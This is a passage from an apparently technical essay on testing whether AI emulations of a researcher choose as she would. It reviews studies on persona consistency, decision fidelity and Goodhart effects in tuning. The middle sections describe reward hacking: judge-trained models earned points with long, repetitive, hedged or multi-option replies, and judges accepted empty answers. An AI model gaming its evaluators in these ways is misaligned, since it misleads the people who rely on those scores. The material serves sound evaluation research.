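The last column of the table is the most direct evidence on whether the consistency score was informative. For each model, Zhang and colleagues correlated the characters' trait scores with their efficacy and found values from −0.22 to +0.09. They conclude that representing a persona accurately and acting on it are distinct. That may well be right, but the correlations support it less strongly than they appear to.

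Most trait scores were near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation for anything to correlate with. The paper is also unclear about which characters the correlations cover. The results table and the statistical appendix restrict them to characters who passed the interview check, but the stated 546 observations are the sum of 403 passes and 143 failures. Including the failures would widen the range and make the result somewhat more convincing. Many of the efficacy figures are very rough, because a character needed only three decision points to be included. If a character's true efficacy is 0.16, there is a 59% chance (0.84³) that its measured efficacy over three decisions will be zero, and such noise pushes correlations towards zero.

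Efficacy also doesn't measure how often a character's choices fit the persona, since a character whose card agrees with the default can make every choice correctly and still have an efficacy of 0. A comparison in an appendix comes closer to showing whether higher scores go with more fitting choices, which is what a developer wants to know. Under GPT-5.5, characters who passed the interview check had an adherence of 0.855, against 0.767 for those who failed, and DeepSeek had a smaller gap in the same direction. Under Claude, Gemini and Qwen, the characters who failed adhered slightly better, and under Kimi there was no difference. Weighted by the number of characters, both groups average about 0.83. Characters could also fail by knowing too much, so this isn't a pure comparison of high and low scores, but one would expect a clear gap if the interviews were a good guide to choices.

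The consistency scores were no better for choosing between models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini had nearly identical traits scores (96.4 and 96.3), but GPT-5.5's characters followed their cards almost twice as often as Gemini's in cases where doing so made a difference.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 play all forty stories without persona cards, then graded its interviews against the missing cards. The model averaged about 79 on each of the three topics, with a median of 90 for traits, because it could work out much of each character from the setting and the scenes so far. An interview score of 96 should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 79. Still, trait scores fell thirteen points over a replay without cards but stayed almost flat with them, so these interviews can detect some persona drift even if they are a poor guide to choices.

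One possible explanation is that describing a choice and making it are different tasks for a language model. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using the Trust Game. A player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. Mannekote and colleagues asked three open models how attributes such as age or openness would affect the amount sent, then had the same models play 50 personas who differed in those attributes.

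For predictions in dollars, the median rank correlation between the predicted and actual orderings was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0 for the 8-billion-parameter version. All three models ordered the personas correctly by openness but misjudged the size of its effect. Their predictions of how much of the variation in payments it would explain were off by 54 to 56 percentage points.

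These are small, old models, and the correlations are coarse, since an attribute with only two groups can give only +1 or −1. The predictions also concerned groups of personas, which differs somewhat from asking one character what it would do. But a developer can easily avoid the problem by giving the emulation an ambiguous result and observing what it does, instead of asking it how it handles such results.

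### Giving the emulation the history the person had

A persona card is only a summary, so an emulation can fit the card and still choose differently from the person. In one script used by Zhang and colleagues, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses. By the last scoring point, the central conflict was settled or nearly settled in 39 of the 40 original stories, compared with 44 of the 240 replays. Many replays ran out of rounds first, and a second human author might also have continued the stories differently, so the models don't account for all of the gap. Even so, a record of what someone chose is a stricter standard than a card.

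Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an early test on this principle in *Character is Destiny*. Their LifeChoice dataset contains 1,462 decisions from 388 novels. A model receives a profile of the character based only on the text before the decision, then picks one of four options. The correct option is what the character did in the book. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy of the models, at 67.95%. Three students who read the full preceding text of novels they didn't know scored 92.01%.

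Much of that gap was not due to GPT-4's reasoning. When the students had to work from the same condensed profiles as the model, they scored 74.78% and GPT-4 scored 68.10%. The human test covered only six novels, but it suggests that condensing a book into a profile loses a lot of what determines a character's choices. GPT-4 did worse when given only passages retrieved by an embedding model, scoring 35.66%, where guessing would give 25%. This is a concern for anyone who anchors an emulation with retrieved passages, though newer models would presumably do better.

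*How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests sequences of decisions rather than single ones. Its benchmark, BehaviorChain, follows 1,001 people from novels and biographies through 10 to 20 actions each. The best of ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, picked the recorded action from four options 57.4% of the time. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 52.8% when the history contained the person's true earlier actions and 42.0% when it contained the model's own earlier picks. A long research session resembles the second condition, because the emulation keeps building on its own decisions.

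BehaviorChain also allows a rough comparison of recorded behaviour with a consistency score. In another task, the models wrote the next action freely, and GPT-4o judged whether it suited the situation and the persona's traits, even if the person had really done something else. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two tasks is about 0.38. With so few models, that is compatible with no relation, and writing an action is a different skill from recognising the recorded one. GPT-4o also ranked second on the recorded actions but first on the task judged by a version of itself.

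#### Real customers

Chen applied the same principle to real people whose choices cost them money. The data are 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. For the main result, Chen used 374 conversations, about half of which ended in payment, and stopped each one at up to three points: 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the parent's messages. At each point, Chen gave a language model the real conversation so far and had it write the parent's next message.

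A second model then labelled the real and the simulated message on a scale *δ* of how close the parent was to buying: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). For a history *h*, the depth bias is

*D*(*h*) = *δ*(simulated message) − *δ*(real message)

In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" (0) and the simulated parent asked about the price (3), so the bias was +3. Both messages follow the same history and are labelled by the same model, so a labelling error that depends only on the history cancels out. Chen averaged the bias over each conversation and compared parents who eventually paid with those who didn't.

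The average bias was +0.09 for buyers and +0.40 for non-buyers, a standardised difference of *d* = 0.38. Among non-buyers, resistance made up 25.1% of the real messages but 13.5% of the simulated ones, while considering made up 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. The simulated non-buyers kept deliberating when real parents were trying to end the conversation, but they didn't announce purchases any more often.

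Chen overstates the match with buyers by calling it almost exact. The simulator's bias for buyers was +0.20 at the first point, +0.28 at the second and −0.20 at the third. It overstated their keenness at the first two points and understated it at the third, so the errors cancelled in the average.

Chen also tried to fix this by telling the simulator that real parents may be uninterested, impatient or evasive. This reduced the average bias over all parents from +0.24 to −0.04. But the bias was now +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, and the difference between the groups was almost as large as before (*d* = 0.34). Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested but not which parents should be uninterested.

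That conclusion is doubtful, because no simulator can predict with certainty who will eventually pay. Suppose half of the parents with a certain kind of history will buy, and that buyers' next messages average 3 on the scale while non-buyers' average 1. A perfect simulator would produce both kinds of message in the right proportions and average 2 for both groups. Its bias would be −1 for buyers and +1 for non-buyers, even though it had made no mistake. The results after the fix also have an average near zero and opposite, though smaller, errors in the two groups, so they don't establish that the simulator was losing interest at the wrong moments. The average of +0.24 before the fix is harder to explain this way, because it means that simulated parents were too willing overall.

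The main finding held up when Chen replaced the simulator with a DeepSeek model (*d* = 0.41) and, separately, when a DeepSeek model did the labelling (*d* = 0.42). But Chen is the only author, all the data come from one service, and outsiders can't check the raw conversations. The simulator had only the conversation so far and demographic facts, such as the child's age, education and income and whether the family owned a home or a car. An emulation with years of someone's notes has much more information to use. Chen also didn't compute a consistency score for individual replies, so the study can't show whether one would have identified the bad ones.

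### Running both checks on an emulation

Both use the same set of research decisions, each with the notes, results and messages that preceded it. For each decision, someone should write a short list of options before reading any answers. In the probe project, the options might be to drop the line of experiments, run one small control, continue as planned, or expand. The emulation should end its answer by naming one option, so that nobody has to infer the choice from prose that sounds like her.

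For the persona-removal test:

1. Save everything the model received at the decision point, and record its choice.
2. Take out whatever the anchor adds, such as the persona description, reminders and steering, but keep the facts of the project. If the anchor is fine-tuning, use the model from before the fine-tuning. Her retrieved papers are a hard case because they contain both facts and opinions, so it is worth running the test once with them and once without.
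3. Run each version several times. If two runs with the persona differ on 12% of decisions, and a run with it differs from a run without it on 17%, the persona adds only about five points to what chance does.
4. Where the person's real choice is on record, sort the decisions into these four groups:

| | Emulation chose as she did | Emulation chose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice without the persona | The default was enough | The persona failed to correct the default |
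| Different choice without the persona | The persona probably helped | The persona changed the choice but did not make it right |

A large number of answers in the bottom right cell should worry a developer most, especially if those answers get high consistency scores. The emulation may have applied one of her slogans and reached a conclusion she would have rejected.

For the matched-history probe:

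1. Pick decisions that the person has already made, and cut the record just before each one. Remove anything written later from the retrieval index and the persona description. As when scoring her own text, unpublished material is best.
2. Give the emulation the record as it was, including her own earlier choices, and ask for the next one.
3. Count the matches. If the options have a natural order, also compute a signed difference, as Chen did. With "drop" as 0, "one cheap control" as 1, "continue" as 2 and "expand" as 3, an emulation that continues where she stopped has a bias of +2. A positive average would mean that it tends to give up later than she does.
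4. Split the cases by something the emulation could see at the time, such as whether the latest result was weak or strong. Splitting them by how the experiment eventually turned out would repeat the problem with Chen's comparison. If the developer has told the emulation to be more sceptical, the average may look right because it now drops promising experiments as well as continuing doubtful ones.
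5. Rerun a few sequences of decisions with the emulation's own earlier choices in the history, as Li and colleagues did, since it will have to work from those in use.

Each answer now has a consistency score and a record of whether its choice matched hers. The developer can compare the two by computing the probability that a randomly chosen matching answer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the score carries no information about the decision, and a value below 0.5 means the higher-scoring answers tend to be the wrong ones.

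This check needs a large number of decisions. With 40 decisions, of which 26 match, a useless score would land between about 0.31 and 0.69 in 95% of tests, so a result of 0.65 would be weak evidence. With 200 decisions in the same proportion, the range shrinks to between 0.42 and 0.58, and 0.65 would be good evidence that the score tracks matching decisions. The developer should also compare the scores of several answers to the *same* decision, where some match and some don't. Otherwise a score that is simply higher on her usual topics could look informative, because the emulation may also match her more often on those topics.

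## What happens when the score becomes the target

Suppose a consistency score passes this check, and higher-scoring answers match the researcher's decisions somewhat more often. The developer then runs the emulation of her with twenty different anchor settings and keeps the setting with the highest average score. Whether the emulation's decisions improve depends on what else raises the score, and on whether the settings that make it sound more like the researcher also make it choose more like her.

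### Picking the best of twenty settings

For each setting, let *S* be how well the emulation matches her style and *D* how well its choices match hers. Across the settings the developer might try, both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A simple model of the score is

*M* = 0.8*S* + 0.3*D* + *ε*

where *ε* is noise with a variance of 0.27, for instance from the choice of test prompts. *S* and *D* are jointly normal, and the noise is normal and independent of both. The weights are invented. They describe a score that responds mostly to wording but contains some information about decisions.

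If style and decisions are uncorrelated across settings, the variance of *M* is 0.64 + 0.09 + 0.27 = 1, and its correlation with *D* is 0.3. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer raises *M* by that much on average. Of that gain, 64% comes from style, 27% from noise and 9% from decisions. Style match rises by about 1.5 standard deviations and decision match by 0.56.

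Tuning to the score helps a little here. If the average setting agrees with the researcher on 60% of decisions, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the highest-scoring setting would agree on about 63%. If the developer could measure decisions perfectly and pick the best setting, agreement would be about 69%. The highest-scoring setting also has a roughly 28% chance of making worse decisions than an average one.

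Now let *S* and *D* have a correlation of *ρ* across settings. For jointly normal variables, the expected gain in *D* is 1.87 times its correlation with *M*, and the same is true for *S*:

gain in *S* = 1.87 × (0.8 + 0.3*ρ*) / √(1 + 0.48*ρ*)

gain in *D* = 1.87 × (0.3 + 0.8*ρ*) / √(1 + 0.48*ρ*)

If *ρ* is −0.5, style match still rises by 1.39, but decision match falls by 0.21. The score improves by 1.87 of its own standard deviations, as before. If *ρ* is +0.5, decision match rises by 1.17.

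Decisions get worse whenever 0.3 + 0.8*ρ* is negative, which happens when the correlation *ρ* is below −0.375. More generally, the threshold is minus the ratio of the weight on decisions to the weight on style. If a score barely responds to decisions, its threshold is close to zero, so even a slight trade-off between voice and judgement would make tuning harmful.

The fall of 0.21 is small, about one percentage point in the example. The developer loses more by missing the nine points they could have gained with a good test of decisions, and by wrongly believing that the emulation has improved.

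Twenty settings are also too few to reveal which case applies. The correlation between score and decision match is 0.30 in the uncorrelated case and −0.11 when *ρ* is −0.5. Even if the developer measured every decision without error, a true correlation of zero would produce measured values between about −0.44 and +0.44 in 95% of tests with twenty settings, a range that includes both correlations.

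### Why voice and judgement might compete

A negative correlation could easily come from limited space. Suppose the anchor puts 6,000 words of the researcher's material in front of the model before each answer. Some of it is polished prose from her papers, which helps the model match her voice, and the rest is lab notes explaining why she stopped or continued an experiment. A setting with 5,000 words of prose leaves room for only 1,000 words of notes. Models can now read far more than 6,000 words, but a developer may still set a limit because of cost or because the model uses long inputs unevenly.

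Other anchors might produce the same trade-off. Frequent reminders of her slogans could make the emulation apply "let's try to disprove it" to results she would drop. Fine-tuning on her finished papers teaches the model her prose, but those papers leave out most of her abandoned experiments. Stronger activation steering could exaggerate her tone while making the model's reasoning worse.

The correlation could also be positive. While there is plenty of unused space, adding almost any of her writing probably improves both voice and judgement, and a model that has lost its persona altogether is likely to be poor at both. An early round of tuning could therefore improve her emulation's decisions, and a later one, when the settings compete for the same space, could undo some of that improvement.

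Passing the check on individual answers doesn't rule this out, because the correlation that matters for tuning is the one across settings. Within one setting, answers may both sound more like her and choose more like her when the software retrieves the right notes, while settings with more style samples may still produce worse decisions.

### Which variant of Goodhart's law applies

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its relationship with the goal. In the regressional form, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. They consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. It describes the uncorrelated case, in which the score rises by 1.87 and decisions by only 0.56. Style is an example of what they call an "ignored additional cause",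 a factor that raises the metric but isn't part of the goal. None of their simple models quite covers the case where *ρ* is −0.5, because there the additional cause competes with the goal.

In extremal Goodhart, selecting for a high score moves the system into a region where the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. An in-character classifier learns from ordinary passages by the researcher and other people. Among such passages, a higher score may well mean a closer match to her. A score above the range of her own passages probably means caricature, but the classifier had no examples from which to learn this.

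Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between the metric and the goal. In an untuned emulation, a falling score can be a sign of drift. If the developer adds an instruction to begin every reply with one of the researcher's stock phrases, the score recovers, but the cause of the drift remains and the developer has lost the warning. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

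The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. It includes "cobra effects", named after a bounty on dead cobras that supposedly led people to breed them. Fine-tuning an emulation on a consistency score resembles the bounty because training reinforces any behaviour that earns the reward, even if the model doesn't intend to game the score.

#### Why decisions can improve and then get worse

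In the normal model, more selection never changes the direction of the effect. If selecting among ten settings improves decisions, selecting among two hundred improves them further. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors with heavier tails can reverse the direction when the measure equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure.

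A simpler case leads to a similar result. Suppose style and decisions are uncorrelated, but one setting in a hundred is faulty. For instance, it steers so strongly that the emulation puts a favourite phrase in nearly every sentence. The fault adds six standard deviations to the score and lowers decision match by one. The expected decision match of the highest-scoring setting is then:

| Settings tried | Style and decisions unrelated | Correlation of −0.5 | Unrelated, with 1 in 100 settings faulty |
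|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.46 | −0.18 | +0.32 |
| 20 | +0.56 | −0.21 | +0.28 |
| 50 | +0.67 | −0.26 | +0.03 |
| 200 | +0.82 | −0.31 | −0.62 |

With 200 settings, there is an 87% chance that at least one is faulty, and a faulty setting nearly always gets the highest score. Anyone who read its output would notice the same phrase repeated in every sentence, but a fault that removes the researcher's doubts about a result would be harder to notice.

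Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall in language models. A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the large model's labels, then optimized answers against a proxy. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

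For best-of-*n* sampling, in which the software generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and at twice that distance the gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model towards higher rewards, the formula replaces the second *d* with log *d*.

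Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain why the gold score fell, since with such noise it would always increase with the proxy score. Either the noise had a different distribution or another variant of Goodhart's law caused the fall. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted preferences barely better than chance. That threshold may not apply to an in-character classifier, but one person's unpublished notes may not provide much training data.

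That study used models from the GPT-3 generation, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as occurring when raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. By that definition, the case with a correlation of −0.5 is overoptimization, but the uncorrelated case isn't, even though its 0.56 is disappointing.

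Choosing among twenty settings is mild optimization by the best-of-*n* formula. The KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 2 for *n* = 20 and about 10 for the 60,000 samples that Gao and colleagues tried. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each step starts from the model the previous step produced.

### Training a model to please a judge

The most direct evidence on training comes from Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict what a person would say next in everyday two-person conversations. Some versions learned from a language-model judge's scores. The judge compared each generated reply with the real one, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for the same information.

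Other versions trained directly on the real replies to make them more probable. For models that reason before they answer, Gandhi and colleagues treat the reasoning *z* as a hidden variable. They maximize the average of log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) over the model's own reasoning, where *x* is the conversation so far and *y* is the real reply. This average is a lower bound on log *p*(*y* | *x*), and maximizing it rewards whatever reasoning makes the real reply more likely.

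| Training | Final judge reward (maximum 2) | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Wins against the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real replies, no reasoning | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The win rates come from two annotators who compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones. They chose the more natural and appropriate reply without knowing which was real. A rate of 50% would mean no overall preference. The judge's reward rose throughout training, but the judge-trained models never won a comparison, while the untrained model won more than a third. Reasoning raised the judge's reward further and made the real replies much less probable.

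The judge-trained models found several ways to earn points. Their replies became very long, repeated recent turns word for word, reaffirmed details nobody had questioned, and included needless clarifying questions. Some put several alternative replies in parentheses. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but that led to new tricks.

An emulation of a researcher could easily raise its consistency score by giving several answers at once. If it recommends dropping the experiment and then describes how to continue it, its response will partly match the real researcher's, whichever option she chose. Requiring the emulation to name a single option prevents this, although the surrounding prose can still be as evasive as before.

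#### How far this result applies

The judge was a model with only three billion parameters. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but the researchers didn't train against that model, so they can't tell whether doing so would have produced other tricks that worked. They also set only a light penalty for moving away from the original model, with a coefficient given as 0.001 in the paper's main text and 0.01 in its appendix. A stronger judge and a heavier penalty might have prevented the worst of the collapse.

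The judge also compared each reply with what the person really said, whereas a consistency judge usually compares it with a persona description. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that even judges with a reference answer often accept replies that have no real content. A description gives the judge less to check against than a real reply does, so training an emulation on a consistency score could well be easier to exploit, though Gandhi and colleagues didn't test this.

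Log-probability has its own weakness, because it depends on wording. If the researcher says "I'd stop here" and the emulation would have said "time to drop this", the decision is the same, but her exact words may get a low probability. Reinforcement learning also tends to concentrate a model on a few phrasings, which lowers the probability of all others. This could explain some of the drop to −10.2. The win rates make it unlikely that phrasing explains the whole drop, but the annotators judged whether a reply was natural and appropriate, not whether it contained the same decision.

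In one example, a mother looks at her sick child's rash and says that she had better take the child to the doctor. The model trained on real replies with reasoning has her stay at home and call the doctor. The model trained without reasoning tells the child to see a doctor. Gandhi and colleagues prefer the first reply because a mother wouldn't send a sick child alone. That reply is more motherly, but it keeps them at home after she had decided to go to the doctor's.

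The speakers are generic too. Gandhi and colleagues trained on thousands of short dialogues about daily life and mention modelling individuals only as a possible extension. Their results are good evidence that a judge's score can rise while a simulation gets worse, but provide little evidence of how much an emulation of a researcher would degrade.

#### Small omissions that reward models miss

Long, repetitive replies are easy to notice. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on subtler failures, using 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one sound answer and one flawed one. In the pairs on law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini rewrote a sound answer to introduce one specific flaw while keeping the same structure and almost the same length.

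Eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of all pairs, depending on the model. They did much worse on some flaws. When the flawed answer had lost its appropriate caveats, one model scored the sound answer higher only 21.4% of the time and another 40%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, had a lower average than two smaller ones.

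These models grade general quality, so the percentages don't measure persona scores in particular. But a researcher's caveats are often part of her decision. "Stop, unless the rerun shows the same effect" is different advice from "stop", and an optimizer that gains points by removing the condition will remove it. Liu and colleagues reduced such errors by editing the reward models, which raised the preference for sound answers by 21.1 percentage points on the kinds of flaw they targeted. They needed examples of each flaw to do this. A developer would similarly have to recognize an emulation's mistakes before correcting the score for them.

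### Training on persona consistency itself

Abdulhai and colleagues trained for consistency because simulated patients who were depressed at the start of a conversation could become cheerful after a few turns, which made them useless for testing a simulated therapist. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with prompt-to-line consistency (the share of lines that a judge finds compatible with the persona) as the reward. Compared with the untrained model, the score rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients.

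These must be relative gains, since the untrained model scored 0.619 in open-ended conversation and the maximum is 1. Applied to the untrained model's published scores, they give about 0.98 for conversation, 0.99 for students and 0.90 for patients. The training clearly raised the scores it was designed to raise. Scores also stayed high in longer dialogues, so the training seems to have reduced persona drift as the judge measures it.

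This probably improved the patients' behaviour as well as their wording. Any judge can detect the error when a depressed patient recovers within three turns, and correcting such gross errors is a good use of a consistency score. High scores are harder to interpret, because a line that says very little can't contradict a persona description, and neither can one that repeats it. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed that, before training, Llama was less consistent than other models but wrote more complex dialogue, and they suggested a trade-off between richness and stability. Some of the gain could therefore come from saying less, and the scores alone can't show whether it does.

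The experiment couldn't test decision fidelity, because there were no real people to compare the simulations with. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 100 patient descriptions, and the students were combinations of learning style and educational level. Human raters reviewed ten dialogues from the trained models, but they rated consistency, which the judge had already rewarded. A near-perfect score means that the simulated patient fits a paragraph of text, which doesn't show that a real patient with that history would make the same choices, such as whether to take the therapist's advice.

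Consistency scores penalize justified changes of mind, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge. This penalty does more harm when the score is a training reward than when it is only used to evaluate finished output. With enough training, the emulation would learn to defend the researcher's published opinions even when she would have given them up.

### Rewarding opinions instead of wording

Models trained to copy text have long tended to improve in style first. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) studied open models trained to imitate stronger proprietary ones. The imitation models improved in style, persona and adherence to instructions but fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving, and crowd workers had trouble noticing these shortcomings. Models are much more capable now, but greater general ability doesn't give them access to reasons that a particular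 researcher never recorded.

In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to reward something closer to those reasons. Their model simulates how a specific internet user would reply to a post, article or email. During training, it also describes the state of mind behind the reply along one of six dimensions: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance or communication style. For stance, it might write "disagrees with the policy". A GPT-5-mini judge compares several such descriptions with the user's real reply and scores each from 0 to 1. Training uses these scores together with scores for the full replies.

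Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then graded how well new replies matched the real ones across six datasets. The average scores, out of 100, were:

| Method (all based on Qwen3-8b) | Average match |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate real replies | 6.5 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 8.4 |
| Untrained, no reasoning | 9.5 |
| Rewarded for matching replies, with reasoning | 10.4 |
| HumanLM, rewarded for states and replies | 13.2 |

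HumanLM scored an average of 16.3% higher than the best alternative on each dataset. Even the best method's scores were low, so simulating a particular user remained very difficult.

Imitation did worst. Wu and colleagues report that the imitating models copied users' tone well but often expressed the opposite opinion, a clear case of mimicry. Gandhi and colleagues got good results from the same kind of training, probably because the two teams measured different things. Gandhi and colleagues used log-probability and naturalness, which favour a model that has learned how people talk, while Wu and colleagues graded whether the reply made the same points. Their grading also resembled the reward used to train HumanLM, which gave HumanLM an advantage over imitation.

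To check that HumanLM hadn't merely learned to please judges, Wu and colleagues had 111 online workers answer questions about their values and communication style, write their own response to a Reddit post, and then rate how similar three simulated responses were to it. HumanLM's response was rated most similar by 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model with reasoning and 27.9% for the version rewarded only for matching replies.

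On the Reddit dataset, training for matching replies raised the judge's score from 20.4 to 23.8. When real participants did the judging, the trained model won 31 comparisons and the untrained model won 34. A difference of three people is well within chance, so this doesn't show that the training did harm, but the improvement in the judge's score didn't carry over to the participants' own judgments.

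HumanLM's lead is more convincing, since its similarity ratings were significantly higher than those of both other models. The size of the lead is less clear, because the paper's introduction gives 55.9% as the share of participants who found HumanLM's response "mostly similar" or "nearly identical" to their own, while the results section gives 68.6% for nearly the same description. The participants also rated overall similarity, which mixes opinion with tone, and they responded to other people's everyday problems without having to choose between two courses of action and live with the result.

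#### A measured trade-off

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) build simulators of the people who chat with an AI assistant. Before each message, a simulator writes a "latent evaluation state", which can include a private thought about the assistant's last answer, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed instructions, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral), and a short summary of the feedback. They trained the simulators on about 130,000 real conversations for which Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred these states.

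The researchers measured realism, the statistical resemblance between simulated and real messages, separately from whether the simulator criticises the assistant when the real user did. Realism roughly corresponds to style match, and criticising, because it is a simple decision, roughly corresponds to decision match. They tested six combinations of the state's components on a 12-billion-parameter simulator. The version with only the rating was best at criticising at the right moments (an F1 score of 76.4, where 100 is perfect) but had the lowest realism, 0.80. The version with all five components had the highest realism, 0.86, and an F1 score of 73.0. Naous and colleagues describe this as a trade-off.

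Across the six versions, the correlation between realism and the F1 score is −0.48, which is below the selection model's threshold of −0.375. However, six points are compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a moderate positive one, and the correlation is slightly positive without the version that uses only ratings. A developer who picked the most realistic version would also have got the second-best F1 score of the six. This is evidence that the trade-off can occur, but it doesn't show that trade-offs are usually strong enough to do harm.

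Training on the evaluations improved the simulators' judgement in a separate test on 909 conversations that people had rated. The 12-billion-parameter simulator's ratings correlated with the people's at 0.40, compared with 0.30 for a model of the same size that was only instructed to act as a user. The figures were 0.38 and 0.24 for the smallest model and 0.38 and 0.34 for the largest. As with HumanLM, the improvement came from training on inferred judgements as well as messages. Those judgements were a model's guesses, though, and a developer emulating a researcher could ask her for her own judgements instead.

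None of these experiments tuned an anchor for a particular person on a consistency score and then tested it against that person's choices. The closest, a study by Wu and colleagues with 111 participants, trained on other people's replies and supplied only a short profile of each participant. So no one has measured how style match correlates with decision match across the settings of a real researcher's emulation, or how tuning affects that emulation's decisions.

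## Building a test from the person's own decisions

To learn how tuning affects a particular emulation's decisions, a developer has to compare its choices with choices the person has made. The developer also needs to know what comparable people would choose in the same situations, and how often the researcher would repeat her own choices. Without those baselines, 70% agreement with the researcher is hard to interpret, because it might be close to the best anyone could do or it might be what any competent colleague would score.

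### Collecting the answers

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write up a set of research decisions in the same form as for the matched-history probe, and have the researcher make them. She should answer before seeing what the emulation chose.
2. Keep her answers, and anything that reveals them, out of the anchor material.
3. Have peers decide the same cases. They should have similar training and work on similar problems, and they should say what they would do themselves instead of guessing what she would do. Their most common answer to a question is the peer baseline, and a question on which her choice differs from it is an atypical item.
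4. Give her the same cases again after some weeks, in a new order and without her earlier answers. The share of choices she repeats is the retest ceiling.
5. Run the emulation on the cases and count how often it matches her first answers. Then score the peer baseline and her second answers against her first answers in the same way.

Two large studies of the general public show how to do the second step carefully. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 US adults with more than 500 questions each and built a "digital twin" of every participant, a language model that answers as that person. They split each participant's record into three files, which hold the answers that define the persona, the answers to 88 questions that the twin has to predict, and the participant's second answers to those 88 questions.

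Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, emulated 1,052 US adults using surveys and two-hour interviews. They checked all 54,694 pairs of test and interview questions for near-duplicates and removed 27 test questions. When an emulation had to predict a personality trait, they withheld all of the person's answers about that trait.

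A researcher's decisions can leak into the persona description in more ways than survey answers can. For example, the colleague who wrote it may have remembered the decision being tested. Her past decisions are also some of the best anchor material, so the developer has to divide them between anchor and test. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins from a long-running German household survey. When the prompt included all the available information, a raw record of someone's past answers produced more accurate twins than a narrative summary did, for each of the three models they tried. A developer who reserves every recorded decision for the test may therefore test a worse emulation than necessary.

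The retest should come late enough that she no longer remembers her answers, but not so late that she may have changed her mind for good reasons. Park and colleagues waited two weeks, and the repeated questions in *Twin-2K-500* came a median of about four weeks after the originals. Research decisions are probably easier to remember than survey questions, so four weeks seems the safer choice. After the retest, the developer can ask her why any answers changed. If she changed an answer because of a new result in her field, she isn't being inconsistent, and the developer should drop that question from the test.

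### Why raw accuracy misleads

The twins that Toubia and colleagues built looked good by raw accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, accuracy is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a question with a scale, it is 1 minus the distance between the two answers as a fraction of the scale's length, so a twin that answers 6 when the person said 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 71.72%, which is 87.67% of the 81.72% that the participants themselves averaged on the retest.

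Random answers would have scored 59.17%, however, and they are a very weak baseline. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared the twins with a predictor that uses no information about the person and always gives the average of other people's answers to the question. In their reconstruction of the test, this predictor reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the twins.

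Ahn and colleagues explain this by splitting each answer into four parts:

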